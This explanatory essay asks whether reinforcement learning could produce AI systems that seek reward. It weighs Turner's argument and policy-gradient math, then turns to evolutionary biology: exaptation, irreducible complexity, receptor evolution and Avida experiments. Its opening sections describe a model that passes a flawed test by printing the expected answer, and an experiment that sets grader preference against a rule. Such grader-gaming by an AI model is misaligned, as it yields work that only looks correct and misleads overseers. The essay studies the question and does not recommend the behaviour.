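# What biological evolution suggests about whether training could build reward-seeking AI: complex functions assembled from parts, and drives that never merged

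## The question and the two lessons drawn from evolution

Natural selection and reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error, both shape a system by favouring whatever scores well. Nobody writes down the finished behaviour in advance in either case, so people who want to know what motives training might give an AI often look at the motives evolution gave to animals. They worry in particular that an AI might come to choose its actions by working out what will earn a high score. Researchers disagree about whether training could produce such a system, and both sides cite evolution.

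### Selection, reinforcement and reward

Natural selection operates wherever organisms differ, pass some of those differences on, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. A gene that makes its bearers slightly better at leaving descendants tends to become more common over the generations. An organism's fitness, or more exactly its inclusive genetic fitness, is how well its genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Relatives matter because they carry many of the same genes, which is why a gene for feeding a sister's young can spread. The organism doesn't need to know any of this.

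In reinforcement learning, selection acts on a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability. The system acts, and a grader (a person, a second AI model, or a program that checks answers) assigns the result a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts it by gradient descent, making many small changes to all of the network's weights, each in the direction that improves the training score. The methods at issue here are policy gradient methods, which make sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward they earned. Language models first learn to predict large amounts of human text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, often on mathematics or programming tasks where a program can check the result.

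Getting reward is easily confused with seeking it. Suppose one model writes correct code because training has made it a good programmer, while another writes the same code because it expects the grader to give correct code a high score. Both get reward, but only the second seeks it, and on ordinary tasks nobody could tell them apart by their output. They differ when the grader has a flaw, such as a test that also passes a program that merely prints the expected answer. In that case, only the good programmer still has a reason to write a real solution.

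Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the essay at the centre of this dispute, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. Researchers at OpenAI have since deliberately created such a conflict. They trained a model on invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in code, while a fictional EU law requires ordinary for-loops. A model that has learned both facts cannot satisfy both the graders and the law, and its code shows which it follows.

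### Turner's argument

Turner thought many people assumed that a system trained on reward would end up wanting reward. Turner's essay argues against this, starting from what an update does. When someone eats a slice of pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process of credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led there and makes them more likely next time. Those thoughts were things like "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". If none of them were about reward, no thought about reward gets stronger. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have become stronger too, and enough repetitions could produce someone who acts for the sake of reward.

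The essay then describes a robot and a human who presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press reinforces whatever computation came before it, presumably something about trash and cans. Later the robot works out that the button updates it. Turner sees no reason why it should now want to seize the button, since nothing in its history has reinforced pursuing button presses.

One might reply that an early robot could stumble on the thought "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it". Turner answers that a robot in a blue room could equally stumble on "if putting trash away leads to a blue wall, do it", which nobody worries about. The comparison is a little unfair, because reward accompanies every update and blue walls accompany only some. Still, anyone who expects the reward-thought to turn up by itself has to explain why it would.

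Put generally, this is the "must exist first" objection: selection or reinforcement cannot produce a thing, because it can only strengthen what is already present. Turner's own position is milder than the slogan. The essay covers only "model-free" policy gradient methods, which learn from sampled actions without planning ahead through a model of the world. It allows that credit assignment might wire separate pieces into a new motive, and calls existing reward-motivated decisions only the most direct starting point. (Turner has also since accepted that pretraining could supply reward-focused thoughts before reinforcement learning begins.)

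### The objection in numbers

The objection has an exact form in the simplest setting, where there is one situation and a fixed menu of actions. Each action a has a score θ(a), and the policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Higher scores give higher probabilities, and no probability is ever quite zero. Write r(a) for the reward of action a, and J for the average reward the policy currently earns, Σ π(b) r(b). The policy gradient is then the one that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use for their analysis:

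expected push on θ(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − J).

The first factor is π(a) because the algorithm learns about an action mostly by trying it, and it tries an action as often as the policy picks it. The second factor is the action's advantage over the average. Suppose the policy produces a reward-seeking line of thought a one time in a million, so π(a) = 0.000001. Suppose also that this line of thought earns the maximum reward, r(a) = 1, while the policy's average is J = 0.5. The push is then 0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.0000005. An action with the same advantage that the policy already picks half the time gets a push of 0.25, which is half a million times as large.

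That figure is an average that assumes training can weigh every action at once, but real training only samples actions. In 100,000 tries, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the one-in-a-million thought never occurs, in which case training can't reward it.

With exact gradients, training does reach the rare action, but slowly. Mei and colleagues proved that exact softmax policy gradient converges to the best action from any starting point. After t steps, the shortfall is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training, so the guarantee is very weak when c is tiny. In the example above, if every other action earned 0.5, the rare one would take a few million exact updates at their step size to become common.

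Turner's essay responds that theorems of this type hold because the algorithm, in effect, tries everything. A person who learned this way would travel across the world to take an extremely rewarding drug, and real learners do not explore like that. This seems right about sampling, but it does not show that any particular thought is too rare to be sampled, which is an empirical question about the particular model.

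A rare action is also learned slowly when an alternative that is nearly as good starts out more likely. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Its average reward is 0.149. Training pushes each action in proportion to its probability times its advantage over that average, which is 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038, for the second-best. The second-best action therefore gains more than four times as fast. By the time it dominates, the policy earns nearly 0.9 on average, and the best action's advantage has shrunk to about 0.1. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy goes quickly to the best action. If the best action is "do whatever the grader rewards" and the second-best is "do the task well", a small head start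 for the honest motive could last a long time.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) makes the same point about language models. Low-probability tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's text) get much weaker updates, even when the best choice is among them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the pattern as the rich getting richer, with the final solution depending on which strategies a model happens to try first. There is some sign of this in real systems too, where *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports growing evidence that the usual training recipes may only amplify behaviours the pretrained model could already produce with modest probability. That evidence concerns reasoning skill and applies to motives only by analogy.

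The formula also leaves out the effect of shared weights, because it gives every action a separate score, like an entry in a table. In a neural network, actions share weights, so an update that strengthens one behaviour can raise the probability of another that has never occurred. How much it does so depends on what the network has already learned.

### Evolution on both sides

Turner's essay considers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it must also select for agents that want it. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), but "it did not get IGF optimizers". Humans want sugar, sex and status. Each of these drives presumably helped spread their genes in the conditions in which it evolved, but none is a wish to spread them, and humans use contraception. If "selected for X, therefore wants X" fails for humans, it isn't a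 valid inference, and the argument about AI needs further support.

The essay also gives a reason for the failure. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training would then favour seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things equally, so the reward record cannot distinguish these motives. The agent could learn to pursue anything that reliably accompanied reward, and there may be many such things. A proxy is something an agent pursues for its own sake that accompanied reward during training, or fitness during selection.

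Writing on AI risk often appeals to human evolution, and some people reject the argument. The usual version is that evolution optimized humans for fitness, but humans do not optimize for fitness, so an AI optimized for X need not optimize for X. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* calls the first claim a technically incorrect shorthand and the second at least misleading.

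Evolution routinely builds things that did not exist before, which is a different problem for anyone who uses the human case while holding the unqualified "must exist first" objection. Animals once had no eyes. If selection could only strengthen what already existed, they would have none now, and by the same reasoning no neural network would ever learn anything, since training starts from random weights. Biologists' short answer is that complex organs evolved from simpler parts that already did some other job. Turner doesn't deny that selection and training can produce new things, and in fact describes reward as "the creator of new lines of cognition entirely". But this point considerably weakens the one-in-a-million calculation.

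Suppose the reward-seeking thought consists of three simpler habits, each of which the model shows independently in one attempt out of a hundred. All three then appear together once in a million attempts. But if each habit is useful alone, the model might first learn to reread the instructions, then to guess which cases a hidden test will cover, then to ask what the checker will look for in any task. If the first habit gets more reward than average, reinforcement makes it common. The second then appears alongside it once in a hundred attempts, and the third can be added the same way. The wait for new variants drops from about a million attempts to a few hundred, plus the time reinforcement needs to spread each one.

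As in the formula, r(a) must exceed J at each step. An intermediate that earns exactly the average reward is not reinforced, and one that earns less becomes less likely. Whether the steps towards reward-seeking earn above-average reward is an empirical question. The example shows only that a tiny starting probability for the finished behavior does not answer it.

### Reaching and merging

The two lessons are compatible because they answer different questions. The eye bears on whether small steps can produce something complex that was absent at the start. Human drives bear on whether selection, once it has many proxies to work with, merges them into one goal. The human case suggests that the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. People can plan decades ahead, and since the rise of genetics they have been able to state precisely what natural selection favours,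 so the reason most of them don't make it their aim is not that the human brain can't grasp the idea.

In AI training, too, reward-seeking could emerge without taking over. Suppose training does build it step by step, and a language model sometimes reasons about what its grader will reward. Other motives also lead to high scores, such as liking tidy code, wanting to please the user, and wanting to finish what it started. To take over, reward-seeking has to outcompete them, and it can do so only on tasks where it scores higher than they do or is reinforced more often.

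Turner's essay mentions one way this could happen. If training covers many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen a maze-solving habit. The essay adds that broad training equally favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities. *Physics of RL* (2026) develops the first point into a hypothesis, supported by a toy model, that more diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

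Turner also gives a reason to expect the merger to stall, and this reason has no close parallel in evolution. An agent that cares about clean rooms and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the reward button would change what it cares about, and that rooms would then stay dirty, so it leaves the button alone. This requires the agent to be clever enough to predict its own updates, and to already have its proxies by then. Fear of drug addiction sometimes works in roughly this way in people.

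## Complex organs built from parts that first did something else

The step-by-step route to reward-seeking, in which a model picks up one habit at a time, works only if each habit is useful as soon as it appears. Biologists have argued about the same condition since 1871, when the English zoologist St George Mivart published a book against natural selection. Mivart accepted that species had evolved from one another, and that selection could preserve and enlarge a structure once it was useful. He doubted that selection could explain how such a structure began, since its first traces would presumably be useless to the animal.

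One of Mivart's examples was the stick insect, which escapes birds by looking just like a twig. An ancestor that looked only very slightly like a twig would still have looked like an insect to birds. Small variations also go in every direction, so Mivart expected them to cancel out long before they added up to a likeness that selection could improve. In terms of the policy-gradient formula, the first step towards looking like a twig would earn no more than the average reward, so the update would not reinforce it.

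### Darwin's answer

Darwin replied in the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872). According to Darwin Online's *Darwin's Origin of species, sixth edition (1872)*, most of its seventh chapter was new and dealt chiefly with these first stages. Darwin conceded that the insects must have started with some rough, accidental resemblance to a twig or leaf, which he thought likely enough given how much insects vary and how many objects surround them. After that, he argued, selection would keep the variations that made the insect harder to spot and discard those in other directions, so they would not cancel out the improvements.

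Mivart also asked about baleen, the fringed plates some whales use to strain small animals from seawater. The Greenland whale has about 300 main plates on each side of its mouth, the longest of them ten to fifteen feet. Mivart wrote that selection could do the rest once baleen was big enough to be useful. "But how to obtain the beginning of such useful development?" he asked. Darwin answered by pointing to ducks. The shoveler sifts mud and water through a comb of 188 thin plates on each side of its upper beak, the longest about a third of an inch. If its head were as long as that of a small baleen whale with nine-inch plates, the duck's plates would be six inches long. The common goose has coarser plates and uses them to crop grass.

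Darwin wanted to show only that small, useful versions of baleen were possible, not that they had existed. He said he was not claiming that the ancestors of whales had mouths like ducks. Until biologists learned to compare and rebuild genes, most accounts of how organs evolved could show little more than that the intermediate steps were possible.

Darwin's more general answer was that a structure can start out doing a different job from the one it does later. His standard example was the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that keeps many fish from sinking, which he believed had turned into the lung. Biologists now think the swim bladder evolved from a simple lung instead, but the organ's function changed in either case.

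Two arrangements make such a change easier. One organ may do two jobs, as the gut of a dragonfly larva both digests food and takes in oxygen, and selection can then specialise it for either. Or two organs may share a job, as in fish that breathe with both their gills and their swim-bladder, so one can keep the animal alive while the other changes. Darwin found the whole sequence in living barnacles. Stalked barnacles have two small folds of skin that hold their eggs in place and help very slightly with breathing. In barnacles without stalks, the matching folds are large and work as gills, and the eggs lie loose. Darwin remarked that if the stalked kinds had died out, nobody would have guessed that the gills had started as egg-holders.

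A century later, the French biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). An engineer obtains whatever materials a plan requires, while a tinkerer makes something workable out of the odds and ends already at hand. If Jacob was right, what a lineage can become depends heavily on what it already has. Biologists still use the word. *Protein Evolution by Molecular Tinkering* (Bridgham, Eick and colleagues, 2010) traces the varied functions of a family of receptor proteins to subtle changes in one ancestral template.

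In *Exaptation: A Missing Term in the Science of Form* (1982), the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but that selection did not build for its current use. They kept "adaptation" for a feature that selection built for the job it now does. Feathers are the usual example of an exaptation, because they probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight. The term also covers features that arose as side effects, with no function, and only later became useful. Gould and Vrba disliked the older word, "preadaptation", because it suggests that feathers evolved in preparation for flight. Many biologists call the shift to a new use co-option.

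### How a helpful part becomes a necessary one

Michael Behe, an American biochemist, revived Mivart's objection in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) and applied it to molecular biology. Behe advocates intelligent design, the view that some features of life are the work of a designer. He called a system "irreducibly complex" if it consists of several well-matched parts and stops working when it loses any one of them. His everyday example was a mousetrap, which catches nothing without its spring. His biological examples included the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that drives a swimming cell. Behe argued that selection could not have kept any simpler forerunner, because it would have lacked a part and so would not have worked.

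The geneticist Hermann Muller had described such systems in 1918, in a paper on lethal mutations in fruit flies. As organisms gain new parts, Muller wrote, later changes come to depend on them, so a feature that was "originally merely an asset" becomes necessary. Losing it is then fatal, although the animal's ancestors lived without it. *The Mullerian Two-Step* (Theobald, 2006) illustrates this with a bridge made of three stones in a row. If someone lays a flat slab over all three, the bridge still works, perhaps no better than before. If they then remove the middle stone, the bridge becomes irreducibly complex, since it fails without the slab or either outer stone, yet people could have crossed it at every stage.

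Behe's reasoning therefore has a gap, because it assumes that evolution only adds parts and never alters or removes old ones. Another critic, the geneticist H. Allen Orr, described Muller's scenario with a part A that does a job badly and a part B that is added to help. In *Reply to My Critics* (2001), Behe granted that A might then change until it could not work without B. He repaired his definition by adding the word "necessarily", so that it covers only systems that must have several parts, such as a flagellum, which needs a paddle, a rotor and a motor to swim as it does. He also admitted an "asymmetry" between his definition, which concerns removing parts from a working system, and evolution, which has to bring them together.

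The new definition avoids Muller's point but not Darwin's. A paddle, a rotor and a motor may be useless for swimming until all are present, but each may still have been useful for something else. Behe's 1996 argument was explicitly about direct routes, on which a system keeps getting better at one job by one mechanism. His complaint about evidence was stronger, because he could quote critical reviewers who agreed that nobody had a full account of how the systems in his book evolved. Biologists do have good histories for some smaller systems.

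### Enzymes in the lens of the eye

A lens bends light because its cells are packed with dissolved protein. Mature lens cells lose most of their machinery and cannot replace this protein, so it has to stay clear for most of the animal's life. Its other chemical properties matter little. Biologists call these proteins crystallins and long assumed that they had evolved for the lens.

In the 1980s Graeme Wistow, Joram Piatigorsky and others compared sequences and found that several lens proteins, called crystallins, were ordinary enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. One in ducks is lactate dehydrogenase, which is also active in the heart, and a single gene makes both. Piatigorsky called this gene sharing. Lens cells only had to make more of the protein, without any change to the protein itself. Each increase could improve the focus a little while the enzyme kept its original function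 elsewhere in the body.

The main lens protein in chickens descends from argininosuccinate lyase, an enzyme that helps make the amino acid arginine. The gene for this enzyme has duplicated. One copy still makes a working enzyme, while the other makes most of the lens protein, which has lost the enzyme's activity. When there was only one gene, a mutation that improved the lens but ruined the enzyme would have harmed the bird. After the duplication, one copy could specialise for the lens because the other still made the enzyme.

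Squid use relatives of a detoxifying enzyme in their lenses, and guinea pigs use another enzyme, so this kind of recruitment has happened many times. It is also a fairly small step, because a new lens protein does not explain the retina or the nerves behind it. Much of the evidence for how those evolved is still the kind Darwin used, a range of living animals with simpler eyes, from patches of pigment that only distinguish light from dark to shallow cups that gather light.

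### A receptor older than its hormone

Aldosterone is a hormone, a chemical signal in the blood, that makes the kidneys hold on to salt. It fits into a protein called the mineralocorticoid receptor, which then switches on certain genes. Mivart's question seems to have no answer here, because the hormone does nothing without the receptor and the receptor seems useless without the hormone. The puzzle is harder because only land vertebrates make aldosterone, and National Geographic's *The Blind Locksmith* dates the receptor to about 50 million years before the hormone.

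Jamie Bridgham, Sean Carroll and Joseph Thornton worked out the aldosterone receptor's history in *Evolution of Hormone-Receptor Complexity by Molecular Exploitation* (2006). The receptor has a close relative, the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to the stress hormone cortisol. Both descend from a single gene that duplicated about 450 million years ago. The team inferred the most probable sequence of the ancestral protein from the receptors of living animals, made a gene for it, and put that gene into cultured cells. The ancestral receptor responded strongly to aldosterone, though it existed tens of millions of years before any animal made that hormone. The receptors of lampreys and hagfish, jawless fish that don't make aldosterone, also respond strongly to it.

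The ancestral receptor probably responded to aldosterone by accident, because aldosterone resembles an older hormone in shape. The best candidate for that hormone is 11-deoxycorticosterone, a simpler steroid that also activates the receptor. When early land vertebrates evolved an enzyme that made aldosterone, a receptor that could detect it already existed, so the new hormone could have an effect from the beginning. A diagram in *The Evolution of Complex Organs* shows the same order of events. Choi's *Affirming evolution of complex systems* reported that when and where the enzyme evolved was still an open question at the time.

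Meanwhile the other copy was turning into the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to cortisol, and the order of its mutations mattered. The team tested two of them in the ancestral protein. L111Q alone nearly abolished the response to every hormone. S106P alone weakened the response to aldosterone and cortisol but left a good response to 11-deoxycorticosterone. Adding L111Q after S106P restored the response to cortisol and left the response to aldosterone weak. The receptor therefore kept working at each step only if S106P came first. According to Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton (2011), in *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function*, the mineralocorticoid receptor largely kept the ancestral functions, while the glucocorticoid receptor became less sensitive to all the hormones and more selective.

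Christoph Adami, who wrote a commentary on the 2006 study, told the New York Times (Chang 2006) that evolution "takes advantage of lucky circumstances and builds upon them." Thornton told Choi that the work revealed a "fundamental logical flaw" in the argument from irreducible complexity. Behe objected that a hormone and its receptor are too simple a pair to meet his definition. He seems right about the definition, but the pair did look like two parts that were useless apart, and it turned out to have evolved in steps.

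In a similar case, sharks and rays make a hormone that no other animals have, 1α-hydroxycorticosterone. Carroll, Bridgham and Thornton (2008), in *Evolution of Hormone Signaling in Elasmobranchs by Exploitation of Promiscuous Receptors*, attribute its role to existing receptors that responded to a range of steroids. In other cases, the hormone existed before its receptor. Animals make oestrogen from other steroids, including relatives of progesterone and testosterone. *Evolution of Minimal Specificity and Promiscuity in Steroid Hormone Receptors* reports that an early receptor responded only to oestrogens. According to the paper, the other steroids were for a long time only steps in making oestrogen, and became signals once new receptors could respond to them.

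Not everyone accepts that starting point. The lancelet, a small fish-like relative of the vertebrates, has an oestrogen receptor that does not bind oestradiol, the main oestrogen. In *An amphioxus orthologue of the estrogen receptor that does not bind estradiol*, researchers inferred that the ancestral oestrogen receptor did not bind it either. Bridgham, Brown and colleagues (2008) drew the opposite conclusion from the same animal in *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation*. The lancelet has a second steroid receptor that does respond to oestrogen, so in their view the ancestor responded too, and one copy lost the ability after the gene duplicated. The damaged copy also gained a function, because it now interferes with the working one and reduces its effects. Either of two mutations from its history is enough to produce this interference. There are far more ways to damage a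 protein than to improve it, so a new function that needs only damage should evolve fairly easily.

### The hummingbird's taste for sugar

Most mammals, including people, taste sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Another receptor combines T1R1 with T1R3 and responds to amino acids, which people taste as savoury. Birds lack the gene for T1R2, and chickens are mostly indifferent to sugar, but hummingbirds live largely on nectar.

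Maude Baldwin and colleagues explained how hummingbirds taste sugar in *Evolution of Sweet Taste Perception in Hummingbirds by Transformation of the Ancestral Umami Receptor* (2014). They put the savoury receptors of chickens, hummingbirds and swifts, the hummingbirds' insect-eating closest living relatives, into cultured cells. The chicken and swift receptors responded to amino acids, while the hummingbird receptor responded to sugars. By swapping stretches of protein between species, the team found 19 changes in the receptor protein T1R3 that together made the chicken's receptor respond to sugar. Consistent with this, hummingbirds had little interest in aspartame, which tastes sweet to people but does not activate the hummingbird receptor.

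This is the molecular case closest to a change of motive, because it altered what an animal seeks. It probably required few other changes. The birds already had nerves that made food attractive when the savoury receptor responded, so a change in the receptor could direct the same appetite to sugar.

The intermediate stages are less clear than for the hormone receptor. Baldwin's team found changes that matter, but not the order in which they happened or whether each was useful when it appeared. Ancestral hummingbirds may have visited flowers for insects and swallowed some nectar with them. Even a faint response to sugar would then have helped, but this is a guess. Birds made the transition more than once. Yasuka Toda, Meng-Ching Ko and colleagues found, in *Early Origin of Sweet Perception in the Songbird Radiation* (2021), that songbirds also taste sugar with the savoury receptor, mostly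 through different mutations.

### From searching for food to searching for ideas

Researchers can't reconstruct ancient thinking the way they can reconstruct ancient proteins, so claims about its origins rest on weaker evidence. Hills (2006) makes one of the more developed claims in *Animal Foraging and the Evolution of Goal-Directed Cognition*, arguing that the control of thought grew out of the control of foraging. Many animals, including flies, leeches, rodents and people, turn often and stay close by after finding food, then straighten their path and move on as time passes without more. This makes sense when food comes in clumps. Hills also simulated foragers with three genes, which set how sharply they turned when on food, how sharply they turned when off it, and how long they took to switch. The populations evolved this search pattern when food was clumped, but not when finding one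 piece of food gave no information about where the next would be.

The link to thought is dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells. Across very different animals, behaviour tends to be focused or even repetitive when dopamine activity is high and to wander when it is low. In vertebrates, dopamine also acts in the basal ganglia, brain structures that help to control movement. Their connections with the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, increase from amphibians to primates. Some human disorders of thought seem to fall along the same scale, from thinking that gets stuck to thinking that wanders. Hills concludes that mechanisms that once controlled whether an animal kept searching a patch of ground came to control whether it kept following a line of thought.

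But dopamine does many jobs, so its presence in both foraging and thought is only modest evidence that one grew out of the other. The simulation helps explain why the search pattern is so common, but it is not evidence about thought. Hills calls the account "a plausible evolutionary origin" and warns against assuming that search in the cortex resembles a squirrel looking for acorns, since many searches may run there at once. Even if the account is right, it covers how animals control the pursuit of a goal, not which goals they have.

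Biologists are unsure even of the order in which simpler mental abilities evolved. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018) looked for an order by surveying learning in invertebrates. Learning that one event predicts another is extremely widespread, and even a nematode worm with 302 nerve cells can do it. Learning from the results of one's own actions, which is roughly reinforcement learning in animals, appears in fewer groups, all of which can also learn by prediction. Perhaps the second ability was built on the first. But failures to find learning often go unpublished, and some specialists doubt that experiments can cleanly separate the two abilities. Learning from results is also so scattered across the animal kingdom that it probably evolved several times, unless many lineages lost it or researchers have missed it.

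### A ring that gained a part and no new function

In Darwin's account, and in most of the cases so far, intermediates are assumed to have spread because they helped. Muller noted in 1939 that a new feature could become established "with or without the aid of selection". In *Evolution of Increased Complexity in a Molecular Machine* (2012), Gregory Finnigan, Victor Hanson-Smith and colleagues described what looks like a feature that became established without selection. Cells use a pump to make some of their compartments acidic, and part of the pump is a ring of proteins. The ring contains two kinds of protein in animals and three in fungi, where all three are necessary.

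The third kind of protein in the ring arose when one of the genes duplicated. The team rebuilt the protein from before the duplication and put it into yeast that lacked both of its descendants. The pump worked, so one ancestral protein could do what now takes two. Each protein in the ring has to bind to its neighbours, and after the duplication each copy lost the ability to bind on a particular side. The losses were complementary, so the ring could close only if both copies were present. A single historical mutation in each copy is enough to recreate these losses.

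Neither loss gave the pump any apparent new function. Each loss probably did little harm while the other copy could still do the missing job, so it could spread by chance. The resulting ring meets Behe's original definition of irreducible complexity, because it fails if it loses any of its three kinds of protein. Its history is a reason not to assume that every part of a complicated system gave an advantage. Likewise, an elaborate mechanism in a neural network may contain pieces that never raised the score.

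### How likely these routes were

Reconstruction can show that a route existed and, in the best cases, that the intermediates worked, but not how likely the route was. If nineteen of twenty lineages had got stuck on the way to a new receptor, the twentieth would look just as it does today, and biologists would study that one. Darwin made a related point about bats, which live on many oceanic islands with no other land mammals but have never become ground-dwelling there. He wrote that a change in which every step is useful needs special conditions, so there is "nothing strange in a transition not having occurred".

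Many lineages have put enzymes into lenses, and both hummingbirds and songbirds converted the savoury receptor, so those changes are probably not very hard to evolve once the right starting part exists. The cortisol receptor, by contrast, needed more than the two mutations described above. Some earlier mutations had no apparent effect on the receptor's function, but without them the protein could not have tolerated the later ones. In *Historical Contingency and Its Ultimate Genetic Basis in an Ancient Protein* (2014), Michael Harms and Joseph Thornton screened thousands of variants of the ancestral receptor for other mutations that would have allowed the later changes equally well. They found only the ones that had occurred in evolution.

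So a function can be reachable by small steps from existing parts and still be unlikely to evolve. That experiment explored the alternatives open to one protein but didn't count how many lineages failed. Counting them requires starting many populations from the same point, which researchers have done with self-copying computer programs and with bacteria that evolved the ability to eat citrate.

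## Experiments in which complex functions evolved step by step

Biologists reconstruct an ancient protein by working backwards from a known outcome. They can also work forwards, choosing a simple starting point and counting the steps to something complex. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, biologists at Lund University in Sweden, did this for the eye in a theoretical model. The American microbiologist Richard Lenski and several colleagues did it with evolving populations of computer programs and of bacteria.

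### How many steps to an eye

The range of living eyes Darwin described made it plausible that a camera eye could evolve by small changes, but it didn't show how many changes that would take, or how long. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, started from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells with a transparent protective layer above and dark pigment below. Such a patch can distinguish light from dark but can't form an image.

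They then changed the patch by 1 per cent at a time, altering a length, a width or the density of protein in the clear tissue. They kept the changes that increased the spatial detail the patch could detect, which they calculated from optics. The patch first sinks into a cup, and the rim shades some of the cells, so that different cells receive light from different directions. Then the opening narrows, as in a pinhole camera. A smaller pinhole gives a sharper picture but a dimmer one, so eventually a lens improves detail more than further narrowing does. The lens begins as a slight local increase in protein density and ends as a ball that focuses light on the cells behind it.

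The sequence takes 1,829 steps. Each step increases some measurement by 1%, so about 70 steps double it. Together, the steps amount to a change of 1.01 to the power of 1,829, or roughly 80-million-fold.

To turn steps into generations, Nilsson and Pelger used a standard formula for how fast selection shifts the average of a trait:

relative change per generation = h² × i × V

Here h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, which they set at 0.5. V is the usual spread between individuals, which they set at 1 per cent of the average. The strength of selection, i, was 0.01, so the parents of the next generation exceed the average by a hundredth of that spread. The product is 0.00005, so the trait changes by 0.005 per cent in a generation. At that rate an 80-million-fold change takes about 364,000 generations. In small sea animals that breed once a year, this is less than 400,000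 years, and animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years.

The assumed values are deliberately low. Selection ten times stronger would cut the estimate to about 36,000 generations. The estimate also assumes that the changes happened one after another, though in a real population several could happen at once.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work, sometimes called a computer simulation, is a theoretical model in which no population evolved. Nilsson and Pelger assumed that selection always favours sharper vision and that useful variation never runs out. They also started with working light-sensitive cells and left out the nerves and brain that an animal needs to use an image. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes an online tool for varying the model's assumptions. Its preliminary results support the original estimate,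 though it mentions the restriction to the eye's geometry as a possible limitation. The model therefore shows that there was plenty of time for an eye to evolve if selection favoured every 1 per cent improvement. Experiments are needed to find out whether the improvements would arise and how often a lineage would get stuck.

### Programs that evolved a logic function

In Avida, the software Lenski's team used, each organism is a program made of a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. A simulated processor runs the loop, and a program with the right instructions copies itself. Copying errors act as mutations, and programs compete because each new copy replaces another one nearby. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started every population with 3,600 copies of the same program. Of its 50 instructions, 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing.

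A program could earn extra processor time, and so copy itself faster, by performing a logic function on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was nand, which outputs a 0 only where both strings have a 1. To perform EQU, a program had to combine at least five nands and move the intermediate results around correctly, and it got no reward if even one digit was wrong. The shortest version the team wrote by hand took 19 instructions.

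The reward doubled with each extra nand a function needed. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The team then repeated the experiment without some of the rewards.

| Functions that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
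| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the "must exist first" objection holds. The reward for EQU was unchanged, but selection had nothing to strengthen until a program performed the whole function. These populations tested about 21 million different programs each on average, against 12 million in the populations with all nine rewards, because they kept smaller genomes and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so the extra searching made no difference.

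The middle row covers 36 sets of conditions, each with one or two of the simpler rewards missing. EQU evolved at least once under every one of them, so no single simpler function or pair of functions was essential. In the 23 successful populations in the top row, the programs that gave rise to EQU already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, usually about seven, but each function was missing from at least one of these programs. The lineages took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, although 16 mutations could in principle have been enough.

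The final step to EQU was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and a double mutation in the other four. But the new function depended on a median of 28 instructions, and disabling any one of them destroyed it. The finished program therefore meets Behe's original definition of irreducible complexity, even though most of its parts had been doing other jobs. In the population that the team studied most closely, EQU needed 35 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. In 20 of the 23 populations, the final step also destroyed at least one older function.

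### Steps that did harm

In that population, 111 steps separated the ancestor from the first program that performed EQU. Of these, 45 were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent and may have come along with a helpful mutation that followed soon after. But the mutation immediately before EQU broke the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had this damaged genome, and the next mutation in one of them produced EQU. When the team repaired the damage in the program that could perform EQU, EQU disappeared, so the harmful step had been necessary in that lineage. They found the same dependence in two other populations.

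Nick Barton and Willem Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, found this less surprising than it may look. They explained that a harmful mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s lasts about 1/s generations before selection removes it. If the harmful mutation arises at a rate μ₁, and a second one that makes the pair useful arises at a rate μ₂, then useful pairs become established at a rate of about μ₁ × μ₂ / s. The chance that the second mutation arises before selection removes the first is therefore about μ₂ / s.

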